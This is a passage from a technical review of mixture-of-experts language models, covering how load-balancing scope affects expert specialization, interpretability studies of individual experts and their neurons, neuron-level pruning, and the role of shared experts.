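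Proposition 2 leads to the same conclusion. In a batch that contains only code, the features that identify text as code are part of the shared direction μ, so balancing pushes the router to ignore them, whereas in a mixed batch they help distinguish one token from another. Wang and colleagues suggest their result may explain why balancing over small batches suppresses specialization, although they did not train models to test this.

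Qiu and colleagues had the processors share their counts of how many tokens each expert received, so that the penalty applied to a much larger part of the batch. This improved models of three sizes:

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 → 512 | 8.17 → 8.04 | 13.6% → 15.3% |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 → 512 | 7.35 → 7.20 | 21.3% → 25.4% |
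| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.78 → 5.60 | 48.1% → 54.3% |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 → 128 | 5.86 → 5.78 | 42.1% → 46.3% |

Specialization also increased. When the penalty covered only a few sequences, no expert's selection frequency for code, mathematics or English literature exceeded 0.15. With the broader penalty, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. The models select 4 of 64 or 4 of 160 experts per token, so an even share would be well under 0.1. Chinese legal, literary and general texts shared many of their busiest experts, and these hardly overlapped with the busiest experts for code, so the grouping followed language at least as much as subject.

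A larger batch makes the count of expert use more reliable and bases it on more varied text. To separate these effects, Qiu and colleagues also calculated expert use from a small random sample of tokens drawn from the whole batch. The perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as the 8.038 they got by using every token, so the variety of the text mattered and not the number of tokens. They also tried weakening the penalty while keeping the small batches, but the best perplexity was 8.154, hardly better than the original 8.167.

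The timing of the change also mattered. In runs of 100,000 steps, balancing over 2 sequences throughout gave a perplexity of 7.383, and balancing over 512 throughout gave 7.199. Switching from 2 to 512 after 10,000 steps gave 7.283. A model that spent only the first tenth of training under the stricter rule thus lost nearly half the benefit, which fits the evidence from OLMoE and OpenMoE that routing settles early.

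Broader balancing slows training, because one processor's share of the text can overload some experts even when the whole batch is balanced. Each training step took 5.8% longer for the largest model. Adding back a very weak penalty for imbalance within each processor's share cut the slowdown to 2.6% and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

Qiu and colleagues think narrow balancing partly explains why Mixtral and OpenMoE showed so little specialization by domain. Another suggested explanation for Mixtral is that its experts began as copies, and both could be true. The best evidence for the balancing explanation comes from models that differ only in how the balancing penalty works, including the pair that DeepSeek trained. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured specialization mainly by how often each expert was selected, so their results concern routing preferences, not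 functional specialization.

### A test with known categories

For ordinary training data, nobody knows what the ideal division of tokens among experts is. Researchers at Amazon designed *MoE Routing Testbed* to supply an approximate answer. They trained small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. These languages mostly use different scripts, so a token's language is usually clear from the token itself. The standard model had a single layer with 32 experts and selected four per token, so each language could have four experts of its own.

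Some tokens, such as digits, punctuation and names, appear in every language. The researchers trained a classifier to guess a token's language without seeing its context, and used the classifier's confidence to separate language-specific tokens from general ones. They built a reference router that sends each language-specific token to the four experts reserved for that language and uses ordinary learned routing for general tokens.

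The reference router predicted text best when it treated about half of the tokens as language-specific, reserving experts for them, and routed the rest without restriction. With that split, it outperformed every fully learned router tested. Reserving experts for all the tokens gave the worst result, even though languages are such distinct categories.

The researchers scored the learned routers with two measures. Purity is the share of an expert's language-specific tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over all experts:

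purity = (1/E) Σᵢ max_d (fᵢᵈ / fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and fᵢᵈ is the fraction that expert i receives from language d. If every expert receives the eight languages equally, purity is 0.125, and if each expert receives only one language, it is 1. Utilization measures how evenly the router uses the experts:

utilization = Σᵢ min(fᵢ, 1/E)

With two experts that receive 70% and 30% of the tokens, utilization is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

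The researchers compared 98 combinations of balancing method, strength and scope, where scope is the number of sequences balanced together. With a scope of one sequence, purity and utilization traded off almost linearly as balancing strength changed. With larger scopes, up to 64 sequences, models could score well on both, and it made little difference which of the four balancing methods was used. But when the researchers limited how many tokens an expert could accept and dropped the rest, specialization fell, and the losses from dropped tokens outweighed the benefits of a larger scope.

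They also trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary data. Balancing over 64 sequences instead of 4 improved predictions at nearly the same utilization. The largest gains were on specialized collections such as arXiv papers and mathematical web pages. Greater specialization probably explains these gains, but the researchers did not measure purity in these models to confirm it.

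The high purity scores in the small models are little evidence that experts specialize by subject matter. A router can separate Thai from Hebrew by recognizing individual tokens, whereas English texts on medicine and law share most of their vocabulary. In a deeper version of the model, however, specialization was low in the first expert layer and high in the last. If routing depended only on token identity, the languages should have been easiest to separate in the first layer.

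### Do the experts divide up the hidden states?

Even if similar hidden states use the same experts, different experts can receive hidden states from overlapping regions. Tian, Xu and Li (2026) measured this overlap in six models in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*. For each expert, they found the 128 main directions along which its incoming hidden states vary. They then divided the average distance between two experts' sets of directions by the variation within a single expert's inputs. A ratio well above 1 would indicate separate regions. Across 18 layers, the ratio ranged from 0.78 to 1.06, so the experts' inputs overlapped substantially.

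The router was still selective. When Tian and colleagues replaced a token's experts with others that handled similar amounts of traffic, the replacements' directions fitted the token's hidden state less well in all 18 layers. The part of the hidden state left unexplained was typically 28% larger. One would expect this from a linear router that sends similar hidden states to similar experts, so the result supports Wang and colleagues' account more than extending it.

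The experts selected for one token tend to cover similar directions, but experts that receive much the same hidden states can still make different contributions. To test whether the later choices are redundant, Tian and colleagues fixed the routes in OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE and added the selected experts one at a time, in order of score. Adding the next expert improved predictions in 24 of 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive. In OLMoE's last layer, the first addition reduced the loss by 0.09 nats and the last by 0.003.

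Ahrac and colleagues tested how much of routing can be explained by grouping similar hidden states. They replaced the learned router with a running average of the hidden states each expert had received, and sent each token to the experts whose averages were most similar to its hidden state, with a bias to spread tokens evenly across experts. Training perplexity was 15.40, compared with 15.01 for a learned router with the same kind of bias. The gap was largest for rare tokens and close to zero for the most common ones.

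This is consistent with the overlap that Tian and colleagues found. Their measure subtracts each expert's average input before comparing directions, while the replacement router uses only those averages. The inputs to different experts can have different averages and still vary around them in similar directions.

### Does specialization belong to the representation?

The averaging router's success is good evidence for Wang and colleagues' thesis, since a rule with no learned weights of its own reproduced most of a learned router's benefit. The thesis also explains why vocabulary matters in early layers and context in later ones, and why very different collections of text activate different experts.

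But it treats the router's weights as given. Different weights would route the same hidden states differently, and the balancing experiments show that training choices affect how strongly routing follows domain. The hidden states also depend on routing, because experts in earlier layers help produce them. Specialization therefore depends both on the hidden states and on which of their differences the router has learned to use. To separate the two, researchers could freeze a trained model and train several new routers for it under different balancing rules. Any difference in specialization would then have to come from the routers.

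The experts also develop together with the router. Ahrac and colleagues show that each token changes an expert's router weights and the expert's own input weights along the direction of the token's hidden state, so both sets of weights build up from the same tokens. To test whether experts use the information that the router responds to, they removed the component along the router's direction from the experts' inputs in OLMoE, while keeping the same experts active. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss between 1.6 and 54 times as much as removing other directions that matter to the same experts typically did. A direction that determines whether an expert is selected therefore also tends to matter to its computation, although the result does not reveal what that computation is.

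The thesis that similar hidden states get similar experts also leaves open whether hidden states are organized by subject. It would hold whether a router responded to grammar, script, writing style, the next word or the topic. Lasy and colleagues suggest that routing depends on many features jointly rather than on a single signal for each domain. Wang and colleagues themselves conclude that understanding specialization is at least as hard as understanding hidden states, which is still an unsolved problem in ordinary models too.

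Domains can also differ in ways that routing doesn't show. Zhou and colleagues found that when two domains use the same experts, the important neurons inside those experts are largely different for each domain. Two domains with identical routing could therefore still rely on different neurons.

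## What does a single expert compute?

Three teams examined the neurons and outputs of individual experts in 2026. Each included OLMoE among its models, but their descriptions sound incompatible. One team describes experts that each perform a narrow task, another describes bundles of unrelated features, and the third finds experts that serve many subjects through different neurons. Much of the disagreement arises because the teams examined different subsets of an expert's tokens.

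### How clean are the neurons?

Herbst and colleagues expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models than in ordinary ones, because each expert processes only part of the text and so has fewer features to store.

Small artificial models offer some support. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) examined 2,000 experts from such models and counted how many features each one represented without mixing them with others. Experts with more of these unmixed features generally received fewer inputs overall, but the router selected them much more often when one of those features was present.

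To test real language models, Herbst and colleagues used sparse probing. A probe is a small classifier that tries to detect a concept, such as "this token is a verb", from a model's internal numbers. A sparse probe may use only a few neurons. The procedure for each concept was:

1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of which have the concept.
2. Find the k neurons whose average activation differs most between the two halves.
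3. Train a classifier on those k neurons with three quarters of the tokens, and test it on the rest.
4. Repeat this for every layer, and for every expert in a mixture-of-experts model, and keep the best result.

They tested 58 concepts on six mixture-of-experts models and six ordinary ones, with k between 1 and 64. The concepts covered parts of speech, program code, the typesetting language LaTeX, and simple properties of text such as capital letters. They report F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine precision (the share of flagged tokens that have the concept) and recall (the share of tokens with the concept that the probe flags).

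With a single neuron, the best experts often scored close to 1, while the ordinary models usually needed more neurons to score that high. OLMoE scored higher than OLMo-7B, an ordinary model from the same family with about as many total parameters. Among the mixture-of-experts models, Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts per token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses one in sixteen.

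The method gives mixture-of-experts models some advantage, though, because it keeps the best neuron found anywhere in the model, and a model with more neurons is more likely to have one that matches a concept by chance. OLMoE has about 1.05 million neurons (16 layers × 64 experts × 1,024 neurons), compared with about 352,000 in OLMo-7B.

The router also contributes to the probes' scores. The researchers tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent it, so the even split between positive and negative tokens may not hold within an expert. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are verbs, a probe that always answers "verb" scores 0.95. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter. Comparing each probe with one that always answers yes on the same tokens would show how much the neuron adds.

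Mixtral has 3.7 million expert neurons and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 4.7 million, so the number of candidates cannot explain much of the gap between them. Filtering by the router might explain much of it, because the filtering should be stronger in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has more and smaller experts.

### Labels for whole experts

If an expert's neurons are fairly clean and the router sends it related tokens, the expert as a whole might have a role that a person could describe in one sentence. Herbst and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, write these descriptions.

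For each expert, the researchers collected the 40 short passages in which its contribution (router weight times the length of its output vector) peaked. They gave the language model 20 of these passages, along with the three tokens the expert's output promoted most at each peak, and had it write a description of 3 to 12 words. They found the promoted tokens with the logit lens, which converts an internal vector directly into next-token scores. To score the description, they gave the same model 10 of the remaining peak passages and 10 from other experts in the layer, and had it pick out the ones that fitted.

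The researchers labeled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels scored above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9. These are some of the roles they describe:

| Expert | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | Chemical and biological suffixes | Responds to "amine" in "glutamine" and promotes word fragments |
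| ERNIE, layer 15, expert 0 | Continuing after conjunctions | Responds to "and" in "boots and the like" and promotes "like" |
| OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | Patent and legal text | Promotes "patents" and "inventor" |
| OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | Closing brackets in LaTeX | Responds to symbols inside formulas and promotes closing braces |
| Qwen3, layer 44, expert 12 | Administrative geography of Iran | Promotes place names and census-style wording |

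The LaTeX expert, whose label scored a perfect 1.0, is their best illustration. LaTeX formulas contain nested braces, each of which must be closed. The expert receives many kinds of tokens from inside formulas and responds most strongly to single letters such as C and k. Its output mostly promotes closing braces.

An expert like this works in a single domain, but it performs one operation there rather than holding the domain's knowledge. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts in general are fine-grained task specialists. The patent expert fits this description less well, and they acknowledge that some experts in the middle and late layers come close to being domain experts.

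To check that the labels described real effects, they wrote new sentences from the labels alone. Each sentence had a trigger word, where the expert should respond, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They chose 10 random experts from each of three OLMoE layers and wrote 20 sentences per expert, or 600 in all. They then ranked the layer's experts by how much each one's output directly raised the target word's score.

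In most cases, the labeled expert ranked first or among the top eight. Ranking first is good evidence for the label, but ranking in the top eight is weaker evidence because only eight experts are active for each token. To rank that high, an expert needs little more than to be selected and to push in the right direction.

As a control, the researchers tested each expert on sentences written for other experts in its layer, and the router did not select it in 80% of cases. OLMoE's router does not select the average expert for 87.5% of tokens, so this result is informative only when compared with the sentences written for that expert, where the router consistently selected it.

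The test measures each expert's direct push towards the target word, not whether the prediction would fail without that expert. Engmann and colleagues found that OLMoE can lose most of a token's active experts in early layers with little damage.

### Do higher scores with finer clusters show narrow tasks?

Herbst and colleagues also offer a numerical argument for narrow tasks, using the divergence measure and vocabulary clusters described earlier. In OLMoE's late layers, the tokens that experts promote differ from the layer's average far more with 5,000 clusters than with 10. The researchers reason that a broad domain specialist would already score high with 10. These are the scores for the LaTeX expert:

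| Number of clusters | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens received | 0.012 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.065 |
| Tokens promoted | 0.049 | 0.111 | 0.136 | 0.294 | 0.349 |

Part of this rise follows from the measure. Merging two clusters can hide a difference between an expert and its layer but cannot create one. If the 5,000 clusters were exact subdivisions of the 10, every expert would score at least as high with 5,000. The researchers computed each set of clusters separately, so a score can fall slightly, though it should normally rise. For example, the received-token score of one OLMoE expert that handles fragments of Asian and African names fell from 0.186 to 0.176 between 1,000 and 5,000 clusters.

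The size of the rise doesn't settle the matter either. Two invented experts show why:

- A scattered expert promotes tokens from a random half of the 5,000 clusters, spread over every broad topic, and none from the other half.
- A narrow expert devotes half of its output to one tiny cluster, such as closing braces, and otherwise matches the layer's average.

If the layer's output is otherwise even, both experts score 0.31 with 5,000 clusters. With 10 clusters, the scattered expert scores about 0, while the narrow expert scores 0.18 if the broad cluster containing the braces makes up a tenth of the layer's output and 0.05 if it makes up half. A low score with 10 clusters and a high one with 5,000 can therefore come from either an expert with a single narrow task or one with thousands of unrelated preferences. The example passages favor the narrow reading for the LaTeX expert, but there are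 no such passages to help interpret a layer's average score.

Subtracting a random baseline does not resolve this. The baseline is the score of a simulated expert with no preferences, and the researchers subtract it to correct for small samples. They analyzed a million tokens, so an average OLMoE expert received about 125,000, and chance would add less than 0.01 to its score even with 5,000 clusters. The simulated expert therefore scores close to zero at every level, and subtracting its score barely changes the scores of the two invented experts.

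A shuffled baseline would be more informative. Researchers could randomly reassign an expert's preference strengths among the 5,000 clusters and recompute the score with 10. If the real expert scored clearly higher than its shuffled copy, the clusters it prefers would be related in meaning.

It is also unclear what the 10 clusters represent. Herbst and colleagues give only one example at that level, and it consists of word stems such as "analys" and "synth". Their examples of subject vocabulary, economics and computing, appear with 1,000 clusters. An expert in economics might therefore score low with 10 clusters too. With 1,000 clusters, the LaTeX expert already scored 0.294, compared with its final score of 0.349.

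### Experts as bundles of unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues observe that text contains far more fine-grained topics than a layer has experts, so each expert must serve several. They consider two hypotheses: an expert serves related topics, such as anatomy and diseases (the domain specialization hypothesis), or unrelated ones, such as anatomy and electronics (the superposed specialization hypothesis).

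To identify the topics, they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state x from a few entries in a large dictionary of features:

z = TopK(A(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here A and D are tables of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. TopK keeps the largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the rebuilt vector x̂ as close as possible to x. For OLMoE, the autoencoder turns a hidden state of 2,048 numbers into 32,768 possible features, of which 32 are active for each token. Because so few can be active at once, each feature tends to match something recognizable, such as words for injuries.

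Next, the researchers estimated which features cause the router to select a given expert by measuring how much each feature contributes to the gap between the expert's score and the score it must beat. If the expert scores 2.1 and the threshold is 1.8, the gap is 0.3, and removing a feature that contributes 0.5 would stop the router from selecting the expert. For each expert, they kept the 20 features whose contributions were most specific to tokens the expert received, and grouped them using descriptions written by a language model.

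By this method, each expert's features span an average of about 11 of roughly 50 clusters in both OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. Features from a single coherent domain would span 1 cluster, and 20 random features would span about 50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰), or 16.6, so the experts are nearly two thirds of the way from a single domain to chance.

One expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b responds to bruises and other injuries, to program code and mathematical notation, to the endings of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes. Another responds to instructions for C compilers and to herbs and spices.

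However, a count of one cluster is a strict standard for a domain expert. The descriptions of 20 legal-text features might mention citations, Latin phrases, dates and numbered clauses, which could fall into several clusters. The method also assigns each feature to at most one expert, so if two experts both respond to legal features, it splits those features between them and fills the rest of each list with other features. Counting the clusters for 20 features known to come from one subject would provide a useful comparison.

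Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral developers' analysis of The Pile with gpt-oss-20b and found that a few experts did specialize strongly in GitHub or arXiv text, though most showed little specialization.

The researchers give two reasons why experts might combine unrelated topics. The first is that features that seldom occur together can share neurons with little interference. Injuries and diodes, for example, are unlikely to appear in the same sentence, whereas injuries and diseases often do. This explanation leaves out a possible advantage of grouping related topics, which is that they may need the same processing. The second reason, which the researchers leave for future work, is that seemingly unrelated inputs might also need similar processing.

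Lasy and colleagues' other explanation is load balancing over small batches, which spreads each subject over all the experts. OLMoE's batches are large, at 4 million tokens each, but the effect could still occur if the training software balanced each processor's part of a batch separately. OpenAI has not published the batch size for gpt-oss. Lasy and colleagues did not train models to test either explanation.

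If each expert responds to several distinct patterns, a good description should list them. The team's method, RouterInterp, takes 45 features per expert. For each feature, it shows a language model passages where the feature is active, both ones where the router selects the expert and ones where it doesn't. The model then writes a description of the expert that covers all the distinct patterns. A second language model uses this description to predict whether the expert was active in each of 100 new passages, 15 of which had activated it.

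| Basis for the prediction | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The 100 tokens each expert receives most often | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels from peak outputs, as in Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

When the language model was given whole passages that were not sorted by feature, its descriptions scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b. They were too general, because they matched 81% of the positive passages, but only 30% of the passages they matched were positive. In one version of RouterInterp, the figures were 64% and 47%. Sorting the evidence by feature therefore helps, although more than half of the passages the descriptions match are still false positives.

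The scorer seems reasonable. On 150 examples it agreed with human raters 86% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

### Why one model gets two descriptions

Herbst and colleagues report that most of their labels scored above 0.8, including those for OLMoE. When Lasy and colleagues applied the same labeling method to OLMoE, the average score was 0.31. Both figures could be right, because the tests were quite different.

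One difference is the mix of examples. Always answering yes scores 0.67 with 10 positive and 10 negative passages, but only 0.26 with 15 positive and 85 negative. Herbst and colleagues also told their scorer to accept a rough fit, whereas Lasy and colleagues told theirs to require that the highlighted token and its context match a specific pattern.

The choice of passages probably matters most. Herbst and colleagues processed 2 million tokens, so the router selected each OLMoE expert about 250,000 times on average. They kept the 40 passages with the highest peaks, about one selection in 6,000, and used them both to write and to test the label. Lasy and colleagues tested the labels on any passage in which the expert was active. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the peak-based label was so narrow that it scored zero.

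An expert can therefore look coherent in its strongest responses but mixed overall. One of Herbst and colleagues' failed labels is a small example. For expert 5 in layer 11 of OLMoE, 11 of the 20 passages showed the "i" in "i.e.", and the language model wrote a label about abbreviations, which scored 0.46. In the other passages, the expert responded to "An" before "swers", to "j" before "ungle", and to drive letters before the colon in file paths. The expert could be doing several unrelated things or one general operation, completing a string from its first characters. Which interpretation is right depends partly on how general a description one accepts.

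RouterInterp aims to explain why the router selects an expert, while the peak-based labels are meant to describe where the expert changes the residual stream most. If an expert's output is close to zero for most of its tokens, its peaks account for a larger share of its effect than of its tokens.

To find out how much more, researchers could sort all of an expert's selections by the size of its contribution and score the label separately on each tenth. If the label held for the selections that make up most of the total contribution, "narrow task" would fairly describe the expert's effect on the model, but if it failed just below the largest contributions, "bundle" would be more accurate.

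The studies agree more than their titles suggest, since neither finds that experts typically cover one broad subject. An expert can also be mixed even if its neurons are clean, because one neuron could respond to injuries and another to diodes. Lasy and colleagues make a similar point about research on artificial models, which examined the experts' weights rather than the router's decisions.

### Subjects inside mixed experts

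Zhou and colleagues looked for subjects among the neurons inside experts. They score the importance of neuron i in an expert for a set of texts D as

Iᵢ(D) = ‖wᵢ‖ × √( Σₜ [p(t) aᵢ(t)]² )

The sum runs over all tokens t in the texts. p(t) is the router's weight for the expert, which is zero when the router doesn't select it, and aᵢ(t) is the neuron's activation. ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the expert's output for each unit of activation. Suppose a neuron's activations on two tokens are 3 and 4, the router's weights for the expert are 0.6 and 0.2, and the neuron's output vector has length 2. The products of weight and activation are 1.8 and 0.8, so the importance is 2 × √(3.24 + 0.64), or about 3.9.

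The researchers used nine groups of text covering chat, code, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, with most subjects in two formats. They split each group's 128 documents into halves and, for each half, selected the most important 6.25% of the neurons in every layer, which is 4,096 of the 65,536 neurons in each OLMoE layer. They then measured the overlap between these sets of neurons, first using all tokens and then only the few token types that occur in every half of every group.

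| Model | Same domain, all tokens | Different domains, all tokens | Same domain, common tokens | Different domains, common tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66% | 16% | 72% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 20% | 73% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66% | 19% | 73% | 30% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 70% | 19% | 75% | 33% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 58% | 15% | 74% | 36% |
| OLMoE | 74% | 24% | 86% | 48% |

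With all tokens included, two samples from the same domain share 58% to 74% of their important neurons, and samples from different domains share 15% to 24%. Random sets of neurons would overlap by 6.25%. The gap between same-domain and different-domain samples remains at 40 points or more when both samples have the same format, so the difference between exam questions and open-ended text does not fully explain it.

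Restricting the analysis to the common tokens tests whether vocabulary explains the gap. Only 6 to 11 token types qualified, making up 9% to 16% of the text. The restriction raised the overlap between domains in every model, so vocabulary explains some of the gap, but 74% to 91% of it remained. The same tokens therefore rely on different neurons in different domains, presumably because their hidden states carry information about the surrounding text.

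Routing alone could still produce such a gap if each domain used different experts. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated what the overlap between domains would be if the neurons inside each expert kept the same order of importance for every domain. It ranged from 29% to 49%, roughly twice the overlap they observed. They also divided each neuron's importance by the square root of the number of tokens its expert received, to remove the effect of how often a domain uses the expert. Overlap within domains still exceeded overlap between domains by 27 to 40 percentage points.

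The important neurons are concentrated in a small share of the experts. For each domain, the 10% of experts with the largest number of important neurons hold 42% to 74% of them. To see whether different domains favor different experts, the researchers took only the neurons selected for exactly one of the nine domains. The experts enriched for a domain make up 13% to 23% of a layer and hold 66% to 83% of that domain's exclusive neurons. An average expert is therefore enriched for between one and two of the nine domains. As a group, the enriched experts also receive more of their own domain's traffic.

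These results show how an expert that receives mixed text can still contain groups of neurons that respond to particular subjects. For example, an expert might have 90 neurons that medical text strongly activates and 90 that program code strongly activates, with 20 neurons in both groups. The router sends it both kinds of text, so its routing record looks mixed. Each token's hidden state then determines which neurons respond, which amounts to a second selection inside the expert. If the expert has more medical neurons than most experts, the router may also send it somewhat more medical text. Studies of routing would then find a mild preference for medicine, and RouterInterp would find features from both fields.

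### Neurons keep changing after routing settles

Much of the routing in OLMoE and OpenMoE settled early in training. Zhou and colleagues compared successive checkpoints of both models and found that the neurons inside the experts kept changing. Rankings of neurons by importance had a median correlation between successive checkpoints of 0.94 for OLMoE and 0.84 for OpenMoE. Rankings of whole experts were steadier, at 0.99 and 0.92.

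Small changes accumulated between the first and last versions, leaving a correlation for neurons of only 0.34 in OLMoE and 0.45 in OpenMoE. Expert rankings also changed, with a correlation of 0.43 in OLMoE, so routing is only relatively stable.

To separate changes in neurons from changes in routing, the researchers selected cases where no more than 5% of the traffic moved between experts but the neuron rankings changed noticeably. On new text, 209 of 240 such cases in OLMoE met both conditions again. An expert can therefore receive much the same share of traffic while relying on different neurons.

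After 20 billion tokens of training, neuron sets already overlapped far more within domains than between them. Later training seems to change which neurons serve a domain more than whether domains have their own neurons. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models*, which also uses sparse autoencoders, reports that its index of specialization does not rise steadily during training or keep increasing as models improve.

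After pre-training, the rankings changed most when developers fine-tuned the models on example answers. The correlation between the rankings before and after that step was 0.97 for OLMoE and 0.85 for Instella, another open model. Later stages, such as training on human preferences, left the rankings almost unchanged.

### What happens when researchers remove the neurons

To test whether models need the neurons with high importance scores, Zhou and colleagues removed the top 10% in every layer for each domain, then ran tests from that domain. Without the code neurons, all six models scored 0.4% or less on two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP. Qwen3.5 had scored 98% on HumanEval before the removal. With either set of mathematics neurons removed, no model scored above 1.1% on the GSM8K word problems. Removing a random 10% of neurons lowered scores by at most 16 points.

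The models clearly depend on these neurons, but the experiments do not show whether they depend on them only for the matching subject. The researchers tested each damaged model only on the domain whose neurons they had removed. They did not check, for example, whether a model without its code neurons could still solve mathematics problems or answer medical questions. The sets also included neurons that other domains use.

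It is also fairly easy to reduce a model's score on a programming test to zero. Removing a random 25% of Qwen3's neurons lowered its scores on HumanEval, MBPP and a harder mathematics test to 0.6% or less. These tests require long, exact answers, so general damage to a model's writing could lower its scores this far without removing any knowledge of programming.

The results for medicine were less dramatic. Scores on PubMedQA, a yes/no/maybe test, fell by 5 to 38 points in five models. In Qwen1.5-MoE, accuracy rose from 14.6% to 46.4% after the researchers removed one set of medical neurons. The original model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, while the modified model mostly answered yes or no.

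Zhou and colleagues then used their scores for pruning, permanently removing parts of a model to make it smaller. Their method, RAMPr, keeps the neurons that matter to any of eleven domains, whichever expert they are in, and removes the experts' other neurons. One version adds up each neuron's scores across all domains. The other scales each domain's scores to the same total, so that domains with large activations don't dominate, and then takes each neuron's highest score.

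With 75% of the expert neurons left, the first version kept 91% to 98% of the models' original performance. With 50% left, it kept 61% to 88%, reduced memory use by 36% to 43%, and processed prompts 17% to 39% faster.

Pruning neurons was not always better than removing whole experts. On GLM-4.7-Flash at 75%, the second version of RAMPr, which prunes neurons, averaged 71.9 points across eleven tests, compared with 69.0 for REAP, which removes experts. On Qwen3 at 50%, REAP scored 60.8, while the two versions of RAMPr scored 52.7 and 40.2. If subjects were organized only at the level of neurons, neuron pruning would probably win more consistently, although the methods also differ in how they score importance and which texts they use.

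The choice of texts had a large effect on which abilities survived. When the researchers used all eleven domains to choose which half of Qwen3's expert neurons to keep, the model scored 4.0% on MBPP and 0.6% on HumanEval. When they used only the five sets of open-ended text, it scored 66.8% and 63.4%, and it kept 80% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests. The first selection had removed neurons needed for writing programs because it kept too many that mattered for other kinds of text.

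## Do all subjects rely on the same small group of experts?

Some experts may handle much of the processing whatever the subject. Some developers design their models this way, including shared experts that process every token. Other researchers report that a similar group forms during training among the routed experts, or that a model breaks down when two or three particular experts are removed. These three claims rest on different evidence, and the experts involved seem to do different things.

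### Why developers added shared experts

Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, proposed shared experts as a cure for redundancy. If they held the common knowledge, the routed experts would not each need a copy and could use their capacity for something more specialized. The layer's output then has two sums:

y = Σ Sⱼ(x) + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

The first runs over the shared experts, which have no router weight, and the second over the routed experts selected for the token.

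DeepSeekMoE tested shared experts, which process every token, in models with 2 billion parameters. The starting point was GShard, an earlier design that selects 2 of 16 experts for each token. Making one expert shared improved results on most benchmarks, with the same total and active parameters. Splitting the experts into smaller ones improved them further. The number of shared experts hardly mattered. With 1, 2 or 4 of 64 experts shared, the prediction loss on The Pile was 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811.

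Dai and colleagues switched off the single shared expert in the finished model and let the router select one more routed expert instead, which kept the computation the same. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, a rise in perplexity from about 6.1 to 11.2. They conclude that the shared expert holds fundamental knowledge that the routed experts lack.

Missing knowledge is probably only part of the explanation. In the same study, an ordinary model with a tenth of the parameters had a loss of only 2.060, and GShard, which has no shared expert, reached 1.867. Routed experts can therefore store common knowledge if they are trained without a shared expert. DeepSeekMoE's routed experts were trained with one, and removing it gave every later layer hidden states unlike any it had received in training.

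### Do shared experts free the others to specialize?

Dai and colleagues blocked each token's highest-scoring routed experts in DeepSeekMoE and in a larger GShard model that had the same loss before any experts were blocked. DeepSeekMoE's loss rose more, which suggests that its routed experts duplicate one another less. But the test measures redundancy, and an expert can be hard to replace even if it doesn't specialize in a subject.

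A more recent comparison suggests the opposite. In *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained matched models with two shared experts and with none. In models with 498 million parameters, removing a shared expert raised perplexity far more than removing any routed one. They also replaced the learned router with random selection, one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers, this harmed the model with shared experts much less than the model without them, because the shared experts supplied most of the layer's output whichever routed experts were selected.

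Li and colleagues argue that this slows specialization because, if changing the routed experts barely changes the output, training provides little information about which choice is better. They trained models at four sizes, up to 2.4 billion parameters, and raised the number of active experts from 6 to 10. Without shared experts, perplexity fell by between 0.87 and 2.23. With them, it fell by 0.29 and 0.58 at two sizes and rose by 0.03 at the other two. Shared experts helped when few experts were active, but the advantage shrank or vanished as the number grew. This does not explain why Muennighoff and colleagues saw no benefit from shared experts with only four active experts.

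The drawback may lie in the training method. When Li and colleagues changed the routing rule so that fewer routed experts substantially influenced each token, the models with shared experts outperformed those without them at every setting. The benefit is also conditional in theory. The analysis in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) favors a shared expert when that expert's way of learning suits the common part of the problem better than the routed experts' way does.

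Shared experts contribute to many kinds of task. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons that contributed most to the words of a model's answer. They called an expert "key" to a task if it held at least one such neuron in 60% or more of the examples. In the models with shared experts, the ten experts that qualified most often on MMLU were all shared, and shared experts also dominated the group that was key to several tasks.

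Much of this follows from the design, because a shared expert can contribute at every token, while a routed expert must be selected first. An expert can also qualify for both mathematics and programming through a different neuron for each.

### The standing committee

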